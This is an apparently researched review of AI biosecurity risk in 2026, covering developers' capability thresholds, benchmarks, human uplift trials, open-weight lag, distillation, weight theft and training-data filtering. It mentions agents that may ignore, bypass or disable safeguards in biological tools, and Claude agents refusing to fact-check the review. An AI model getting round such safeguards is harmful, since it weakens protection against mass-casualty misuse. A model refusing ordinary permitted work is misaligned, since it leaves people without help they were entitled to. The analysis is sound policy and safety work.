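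Developers use such results to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with existing weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the company's public evidence, describes CB-2 as the point at which a well-resourced team could replace extremely specialised experts with a model.

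Anthropic has treated its recent leading models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It gave Mythos 5 this rating in June 2026, but called the judgement on CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. It gave Claude Opus 5 the same rating in July. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated that model the same way, "with some uncertainty", and the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated that model as CB-1. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either.

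The evidence for the November decision came mainly from an exercise with experts. Teams had 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on one of two stand-in problems, involving either rare-earth metals or bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders then marked their reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card:

- The graders thought that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5 had been 8.4.
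- Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it.
- No report, for this model or any earlier one, has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

If 16 hours is two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the teams worked about seven and a half times as fast as they would have without the model. For teams using Opus 5.5, the figure is about four times. The plans in the reports were still not very feasible. Anthropic found that the model was good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but had poor judgement about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. No team did the same task without the model, so both the estimates and the participants' answers are opinions.

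Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each of these documents, agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company knows what score would have led to the opposite one. This is a serious gap because outsiders have to trust Anthropic's overall judgement. They could check the decision if the company had announced in advance that, say, a feasibility score of 6 would trigger CB-2. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company also changed the threshold in August, between the decisions on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, by updating its definition for novel weapons. MCNAIR objects to how heavily Anthropic relies on tests that need many expert participants, and wants third parties to run their own tests.

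OpenAI also has two levels, called High and Critical. The first model it treated as High in biology was ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025. The company said at the time that it was being cautious and had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes biological safeguards at several points along the path to harm, and reserves the most sensitive capabilities for trusted users. It rates its later GPT-6 Astra as Critical, but for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind has an early-warning level below its thresholds, and placed Gemini 2.5 Deep Think at that level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge in the model's August 2025 model card.

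A High or CB-1 label is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds, because a company may apply it when it merely cannot rule the danger out. The label means that the company has decided to add protections. Anthropic has so far handled uncertainty about CB-2 differently, admitting doubt but leaving the models below that threshold.

### The distance between a score and a risk

Old benchmarks stop being useful as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, studied this for the research organisation RAND with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of whoever answers it. In a simple version,

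**chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))**.

A benchmark full of easy questions will show almost no progress even while a model is improving. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit. On a question whose difficulty equals its old ability, its chance of success goes from 50% to 73%. On a question three units easier, it goes from 95% to 98%, which a tester could easily miss. Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks, which in theory matter more to real-world risk.

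Harder questions would fix that problem, but even a perfect exam would not measure risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review by a data scientist with about 15 years in and around biodefence, is mostly about what biosecurity tests measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. The people who write the tests accept that there is a gap. In *2025 in Review* (2026), Mueller and Donoughe, who lead SecureBio and its AI work, call the link between benchmark scores and real-world danger "an open question", even though all the main frontier labs cite the organisation's tests.

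A benchmark mainly helps estimate the chance of success, one of the three quantities in the expected-harm formula, and it covers only part of that. It leaves out materials, money, manual skill and the user's ability to recognise and describe a problem. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test describe each problem clearly, often with a good picture, because experts wrote them. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention, or even that it has failed. Only trials with people can show how much that matters.

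Turner also ran into the safeguards while preparing the review. He asked a group of Claude agents to check its facts, but nearly every model he tried eventually refused because of the subject matter, so he finished the checking by hand. This is a single anecdote, but the safeguards are not supposed to stop users like him.

The limited evidence on different users suggests that the models help experts more than novices. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. One version proposed a set of experiments that largely matched a real follow-up study that nobody had yet published. SecureBio concluded that the model probably has limited value to novices because it discusses concepts but withholds practical details, though it might still help experienced people choose a direction and find the bottlenecks.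 When GPT-5.6 Sol was tested without its outer safeguards, SecureBio's experts reported "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks, although a human still had to supply judgement. These are the impressions of a few specialists, but they suggest that AI amplifies existing skill more than it replaces it.

Steady scores could also hide a sudden change. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way round the models' remaining weaknesses, and is "not convinced" that Anthropic's method would detect this in advance. That fear is reasonable. If a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and a model's help gives a 95% chance of success on nine of them but only 10% on the last, the whole project succeeds about 6% of the time. If a new model raises the weak step to 90% and changes nothing else, the average score across the ten steps rises from 86.5% to 94.5%, which looks like ordinary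 progress, but the project's chance of success rises from 6% to 57%.

The numbers are invented, and real teams can repeat a failed step, so the jump would probably be less sharp. The example still suggests that testers should watch a model's worst step more closely than its average performance. Anthropic says the worst step for Mythos 5.2 is judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

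## Trials with people: how much access to a model helps

In an uplift trial, researchers give two groups of people the same task. One group can use an AI model as well as the internet, and the other has only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other ways, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. Internet access is a sensible baseline because a chatbot that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger.

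Recent trials on written plans and computer tasks have found large gains. The only sizeable laboratory trial found no clear gain, but it tested models from mid-2025.

### Written plans

RAND ran the best-known early trial, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Fifteen teams of three researchers acted as groups planning a biological attack. Eleven teams could use one of two models from the summer of 2023, and four had only the internet. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan for one of four fictional scenarios.

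Eight specialists marked each plan from 1 to 9, once for its biology and once for its practicality. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two marks, which falls further than an ordinary average when one mark is low. A plan with 9 for biology and 1 for practicality would get 3 (the square root of 9 × 1) instead of 5. The teams with a model did not score significantly higher, meaning chance could easily explain any difference.

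The control group was very small, with only four teams, and three of the eleven teams with a model had little experience in biology. Mouton and colleagues thought differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model. If so, the exercise could have missed a moderate benefit. They also said they had not measured how far the models were from being useful.

OpenAI ran a larger trial of GPT-4 in early 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* explains that the biologists used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Access to the model raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and by 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists,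 warned readers not to treat the RAND and OpenAI results as conclusive, given the limits of both studies.

In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* made the opposite claim, that people with modest scientific backgrounds write "significantly stronger" plans for acquiring biological weapons when they have a frontier model. The Commission, an American panel based at the Atlantic Council think tank, cites no study for this claim. The closest published match is a set of trials that Anthropic ran on its own models.

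Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. People with the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher, and their plans contained far fewer errors that would have caused the plan to fail.

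According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten people, recruited by Anthropic through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. In groups this small, one or two unusually able people can move the average a good deal. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the Commission's sentence makes the result sound more general than it is.

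Even so, the difference from RAND's result is probably not all due to chance. The models were about two years newer and no longer refused requests, whereas RAND's teams used models that could refuse. These trials can't show how much of the difference came from each change. Anthropic calls its trials "imperfect proxies" for a real attempt because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and the person's persistence.

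### Biology on a computer

Computer tasks with known answers are easier to mark than written plans, which no one carries out. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of such tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. If the control group had got 10% of the answers right, for example, the group with models would have got about 42%. The uncertainty is wide, from 2.63 to 6.87 times, but even the low end is a large effect.

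For four of the task sets, Zhang and colleagues also had results from experts who used only the internet. The novices with models beat these experts on three of the four. But models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so some novices must have ignored good answers or failed to get them from the model.

This makes the result weaker evidence about people. If a model can answer a question by itself, a novice can score well by copying the answer, so the trial partly repeats the benchmark. Copying is still uplift, since someone who needs the answer doesn't have to understand it, but it stops working when the next step is physical.

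Epoch AI concluded that the tests done before the large laboratory trial provided no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It also thought that those tests could reveal only a limited amount, and that settling the question would probably take physical trials.

### From pilot studies to a large laboratory trial

The first laboratory trials were tiny. In 2024, Anthropic ran one with eight people doing basic procedures and saw no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. The tasks were so easy that the model had little room to help, so the pilot revealed little about its effect.

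*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos in which beginners attempted a common but complex procedure. Some had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and others had only the internet. The paper distinguishes uplift in knowledge, which earlier studies had measured, from what it calls "real uplift", which appears only when people do the lab work. With ten participants at most, the pilot was useful mainly as a test of the method.

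The Frontier Model Forum then announced a much larger study, which it funded with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. In *Latest from the FMF*, the Forum promised to compare two groups of novices, one with AI and one without, and to have independent biosafety and security experts review the results before publication. The results came out in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a trial by the non-profit Active Site and names both organisations as funders.

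An industry body paid for this study of its members' products, which is a reason for caution. The funders commented on the design, and each had a seat on the advisory board, which authorised publication. But Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the design. It would also have been hard to bias the result, because the team registered its main measure of success before the participants started work, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which ones came from the group with models.

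### What the 153 novices did

Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston who had very little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. The trial randomly assigned 77 to a group with access to models and 76 to a group with only the internet. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

The tasks were harmless, but together they resembled the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus that cannot multiply by itself. For each task, participants got a goal and a list of what was in stock, including things they did not need. They got no instructions, so they had to find a procedure, choose the materials and work out how to use the equipment.

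The group with models could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the classifiers switched off. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through the trial. All participants had a four-hour introduction to using such models before they were randomly assigned to groups.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share who completed each task:

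| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The main measure, in the last row, was completion of the core set. Five people completed it without a model and four with one, which is not a significant difference. None of the differences on single tasks was significant either when the analysis included everyone who had started.

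Some results suggest that the models helped partially. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models reached 21 of them. That group also succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with models completed the cell task, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because excluding people who left early can undo the balance that random assignment created.

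Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access to the models came to think they were less helpful, while those without access became surer that the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Many participants didn't use everything the models could do, since 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture. However, heavier users did no better on the cell task, which is evidence against the idea that more practice with chatbots would have changed the result.

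### What a result based on nine people can rule out

Only nine people completed the core set, so the main comparison is very sensitive to chance. If two more people with access to a model had succeeded, their rate would have been 7.8% and the models would have appeared to help slightly.

Hong and colleagues express the result as a ratio:

**risk ratio = completion rate with models / completion rate without = 5.2% / 6.6% ≈ 0.79.**

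The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut a beginner's chances by about three quarters or multiplied them by about two and a half. A fivefold improvement is very unlikely, but a doubling is possible.

Active Site chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% of people to finish the tasks without models and 40.4% with them. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and only 6.6% finished without models. At that rate, if models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate to about 12%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had.

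Far fewer people with models finished than forecasters expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would finish without models and 27% with them. At 27%, about 21 of the 77 participants with models would have finished, but four did.

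The forecast ratio, 27 to 12, is 2.25, which is inside the trial's confidence interval. The trial therefore refuted the forecast of how many beginners would succeed with a model more clearly than the forecast of how much a model multiplies the chance of success. It does not prove that models do not help.

Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less trust than the main result. A factor of 1.42 is far below the tenfold increase for unskilled people in the earlier hypothetical example, but small factors on several steps can multiply into a larger one.

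The successes also seem to have clustered in the same people. Participants had to succeed with the cells before they could try to produce the virus. If success at producing the virus had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, about 2% of the internet group (12% × 18%) would have completed the core set, but three times as many did. A few people were evidently much better at all the tasks. They would be the more worrying users, and an average over 77 beginners is a poor measure of how much a model would help them.

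After seeing the results, the forecasters slightly lowered their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage, from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the estimate rose to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success thus raised the estimate to little more than double the original 0.3%, presumably because laboratory work is only one of the things an attacker needs.

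### Missing skill or bad advice?

The usual explanation for the gap between written and laboratory results is tacit knowledge. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under someone experienced. On this view, models have made instructions easier to find, but beginners already had enough instructions. The popularity of YouTube in the trial fits this explanation well, since a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like in a way that text can't.

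Marking also widens the gap, because a written plan can earn credit for each good part, while someone who got nearly everything right in the laboratory received no credit on the main measure. Wrong answers also matter more at the bench, where a beginner who doesn't recognise one may lose a week rather than a few marks.

But the tacit-knowledge explanation doesn't fit all of the results. Keeping cells alive should have depended most on a trained eye and careful hands, yet more than half of the people without models managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder for them, though part of that task was a puzzle that a person could solve on a computer. The virologists were the worst at predicting the trial. Their median forecast was that 30% of beginners would finish without AI. There were only 17 of them, but it is odd that the people with the most tacit knowledge rated it as such a low barrier.

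In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published a second look at the trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They went through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for the DNA task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and a suitable way of joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people with access to models as having requested the right materials. Of these, 12 succeeded, so the other 44 appeared to have failed during the laboratory work.

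Many of those people had ordered both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people began their last attempt with choices that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied. The models had often given incorrect advice, so many people failed before their manual skill could matter.

The 41% is probably too high for beginners in general, because people who noticed bad advice may also have been better with their hands. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that those who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway. Their finding still changes what the trial implies about future models, because more training data can correct wrong advice even though it cannot give a beginner manual skill. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found. The newer models also cope better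 with badly worded questions, which is the kind beginners ask.

The worried reading of the trial therefore rests on a specific mechanism as well as the general improvement in models. The companies are also working on some of the models' remaining weaknesses. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks that require a model to interpret raw laboratory data, including failed experiments and unclear images. A beginner would need that kind of help when something goes wrong.

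No one has yet shown that these improvements carry over to people. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described greater uplift from newer models as something that future studies could find. After seeing the first results, the forecasters expected 7% of people with models to finish the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those figures look low given how much of the DNA task went wrong for reasons that newer models can fix. The sceptics were right about the models in the trial. Whether they are also right about 2026 models depends on how much of the failure came from manual work, which the second look has made less certain.

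### Beginners, experts and real attackers

The trial directly tested only whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial who also built the GovAI model of epidemic risk, makes this point in an essay for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

An expert already has the manual skill that the participants lacked, and can tell when a model is wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest that even basic university training in biology may help people get more from a model, because people with that training ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the biologists gained more than the students, although the difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of the models on the cell task, but most of their participants had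 little experience (84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale).

State programmes are even further from what these trials have tested. They can hire people who know the standard procedures, so a trial of those procedures would show little improvement. Advice on new problems might help them, but Righetti expects trials of that to be much harder to run, because teams of experts are hard to recruit, success at original research is hard to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

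Even for beginners, the trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, and split the work into separate tasks with clear goals. An attacker would have to arrange all of that in secret, but could also take longer than eight weeks, ask other people for help, and use software that makes models easier to work with. Righetti says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

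Righetti would like to see a trial about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark, and he thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial also took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so trial results will nearly always describe older models than those in use. Righetti therefore thinks companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and tighten them if a trial does show that. He notes that this works only for models that a company can still control after release.

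## How fast the capability leaves the labs: open weights, distillation and theft

Tightening the safeguards on a hosted model achieves less once people can download an equally good one. In 2026, open-weight models trailed the best hosted models by roughly three to eight months, depending on who measured. Some developers have tried to shorten this lag through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of hosted ones. Anyone who stole a hosted model's weights would have its capability immediately.

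### The lag in general ability

Epoch AI estimated the average lag for the first five months of 2026. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a later model from a Beijing company. The newest figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days open models took to reach earlier record scores.

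| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May | Best available each day | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.2, which roughly matched it, was released six months later, in June 2026.

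Part of the disagreement comes from how each group decides that an open model has caught up. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Suppose an open model scores 150 in May, and the closed record was 151 in January and 158 in February. If the uncertainty covers a one-point gap but not an eight-point gap, the open model counts as level with January's record, and the lag is about four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to score higher, the average lag grew to six months.

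The choice of tests matters even more. V4 Pro trails the leading American models by about two months on DeepSeek's own results and about eight months on CAISI's. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which developers could not have tuned their models to. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse on private tests, so its own estimate of the gap may be too small. It may also be too small because the leading companies don't always release their best models. For unfamiliar work, the longer estimates are probably more accurate.

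The lag also differs by subject. In computer hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. UK AISI found a gap of four to seven months on its own hacking tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

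Someone who downloads a model may not have the hardware to run it. CAISI used data-centre chips to run both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year. People who cannot wait can pay a commercial service to run a large open model for them. The service can see their requests if it chooses to, but the model's developer cannot.

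The lag also depends on whether companies keep publishing their weights. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports that Alibaba may be moving from open to closed releases to make more money (NTI, 2026). If other Chinese companies did the same, the lag would grow even if safeguards did not improve.

### The lag in biology

Neither Epoch AI nor CAISI gives a separate lag for biology, so the evidence has to come from scores on individual tests. Those scores suggest a smaller gap than the general estimates do. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's leading model, the results on science questions were close:

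| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience (hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology) | 74% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 90% | 96% |
| PortBench (private software test) | 44% | 78% |

On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead. Every 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so its odds were about 14 times higher (10^(460/400)). On FrontierScience alone, the ratio was about 1.3 (79/21 divided by 74/26). The real gap in science is probably somewhat larger, because the science tests are public and the models already answer most of the questions correctly, which leaves little room for the better one to pull ahead.

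Anthropic's BioMysteryBench, a more practical test, gives similar results. It gives an agent real biological data without the labels and asks it to work out, for example, where a sample came from. In the November rankings of Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 81%. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 76% and the older Kimi K3 scored 73%, slightly more than the 71% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in which SecureBio's experts had found "meaningful expert uplift". However, Vals AI counts refusals as failures, which can lower the scores of closed models with strict classifiers. Analysing data is also a different skill from the laboratory troubleshooting that worries biosecurity specialists.

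The newest model that participants in Active Site's laboratory trial could use was GPT-5, from August 2025. By CAISI's measure, which is the least favourable to open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro had matched GPT-5 by April 2026. So anyone can now download a model about as capable as the ones that gave beginners no clear advantage in the laboratory. But GLM-5.2 and the Kimi K3 models are more capable than that, and the trial is much weaker evidence about them. A company's precautions also apply to a given level of ability only briefly. OpenAI first added its High-level biology protections in July 2025, and about nine months later people could download a model of similar general ability without those protections.

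Open-weight models have some safeguards, but weaker ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models on 542 prompts written by 15 biologists with doctorates. A model should refuse 249 of the prompts no matter who asks, and should discuss another 149, about sensitive research, only with verified researchers. The other 144 are harmless. The most cautious models refused nearly all the dangerous and sensitive prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of them.

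CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the models answered and in how much detail, but didn't check accuracy. It calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because someone who runs it on their own computer can remove its refusals.

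Safeguards on closed models still protect whatever the newest models can do that open ones can't. SecureBio estimates that open models lag by about four months, so each new capability stays protected for about that long. SecureBio's conclusion that even the strongest safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable, permissive open models are freely available is therefore too broad, though it is true of anything an open model can already do.

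### Distillation

Companies often distil their own models, training a smaller one on a larger one's answers to get a cheaper version. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, objects to covert distillation of someone else's model on an industrial scale, usually through fake accounts, stolen payment cards and stolen passwords. Since February, Anthropic says, it has disrupted such campaigns by seven laboratories based in China. It gives these totals for five of them:

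| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba's total looks more exceptional than it was because the totals cover different periods. If its campaign ran for the full three months, it averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, compared with about 0.9 million for DeepSeek over two weeks. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says the answers helped train three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models.

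The campaigns mostly targeted programming, reasoning and agentic ability, and Anthropic does not describe any that targeted biology. But in its own research on distillation, Anthropic found that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can help people do dangerous things in biology even when those answers contain little biology. It attributes this to general reasoning, which it says affects performance on nearly every task. A student model's original training usually includes a good deal of biology, and better reasoning could help the model use it.

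Anthropic gives no figures for this effect, so outsiders can't judge its size, and the company has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its products. The mechanism is still plausible, and if it is real, blocking biology questions from suspicious accounts would not stop the people behind those accounts from acquiring some biological ability.

Anthropic's safeguards, however, do not transfer to the copy. The classifiers stay on Anthropic's servers, and the rival decides what its own model should refuse.

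Safeguards can slow copying. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking ability of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because Fable's safeguards interfered. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which they judged less well protected. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were not available to the public. Withholding a model therefore seems to protect it from distillation, but strong safeguards on a public model may just lead copiers to use a competitor's model instead.

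Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling them, showed them Claude's answers and kept the exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. This form of distillation also meant that an American company could read questions that people thought they were sending to a Chinese model.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly answered the charge in talks in July by defending distillation as a standard technique. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) notes that the practice is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and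 Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

The two governments are partly arguing about different things. The Chinese officials say distillation is a standard technique, and Anthropic agrees. Anthropic objects to how the companies got access, and the fact that distillation is standard doesn't justify using stolen payment cards.

How much of the Chinese models' progress depends on distillation matters more for biosecurity. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, catching more fake accounts should make the lag noticeably longer, but if the others are right, the companies would catch up almost as fast without distillation. Anthropic has started requiring some suspicious users to verify their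 identity and now shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full version, which makes the answers less useful for training.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model itself, possibly before its release, whereas distillation produces an imperfect copy. The thief can also run the model without the developer's classifiers.

The best-known outside study of weight theft is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. It identifies 38 kinds of attack and defines five security levels. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. It concludes that protecting weights against such states would take much more investment over several years.

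Anthropic strengthened its security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, mainly because of concern about biological and other mass-casualty weapons. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes more than 100 controls, aimed primarily at sophisticated non-state attackers. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, which works because the weights are so large. In a hypothetical case where a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and only 10 gigabytes a day can leave unnoticed, a thief would need 100 days to copy it, giving the security team that long to detect the theft.

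Those measures were not designed to stop the most capable states, the attackers at the top of RAND's scale. Outsiders have little way to check how well any company's controls work, because publishing the details would help thieves. Insiders are a risk too, as the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 showed.

A theft would probably spread the capability less widely than an open release. A state that stole a model would have good reasons to keep it secret and would need data-centre hardware to run it. But a state can employ trained biologists, who seem to gain more from AI than beginners do, and the developer might never learn of the theft. After a public release, health agencies and sellers of synthetic DNA at least know what they have to prepare for.

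### Agents that rebuild restricted tools

Some owners of specialised biological tools share them only with approved users, or leave dangerous data out of their training. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum warned that AI agents may increasingly be able to work around both precautions. An agent could rebuild parts of a restricted tool from published science, help a user restore an ability that the tool's developers had removed, or find a different tool that does much the same job. In SecureBio's test of rebuilding, GPT-5.6 Sol's copies reached 82% of the originals' reported performance on average, but that figure doesn't show whether the copies fall short in the abilities that matter for misuse.

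Safeguards built into biological tools are unlikely to be enough either. The Forum cites experiments by RAND researchers which suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. It therefore wants protections in several places, including the general-purpose model, the software that runs the agent and the computers that run the tool, with human review for the riskiest work. It also wants developers to test whether their models can rebuild deliberately restricted tools. These measures are realistic for hosted agents, but the Forum is more worried about open-weight models, because users can alter them and connect them to whatever they like.

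### Filtering the training data

If people can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, its developer could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a biological model trained on genomes, excluded the sequences of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from April 2026, concludes that filtering a biological model's training data slows or deters people who want to misuse the model but doesn't block them outright. It cites two studies in which researchers trained Evo 2 further on data its developers had left out. One of the studies partly restored the abilities that the filtering was meant to remove. Such retraining used to take time and experience in computational biology, but GovAI argues that AI coding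 assistants, which combine programming and biology knowledge, are lowering that requirement.

Filtering has held up better in language models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects, and extensive further training on such text did not easily restore the knowledge. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. An agent that can search the internet might find such information itself, so a filtered model that reasons well could be more capable in use than in a test.

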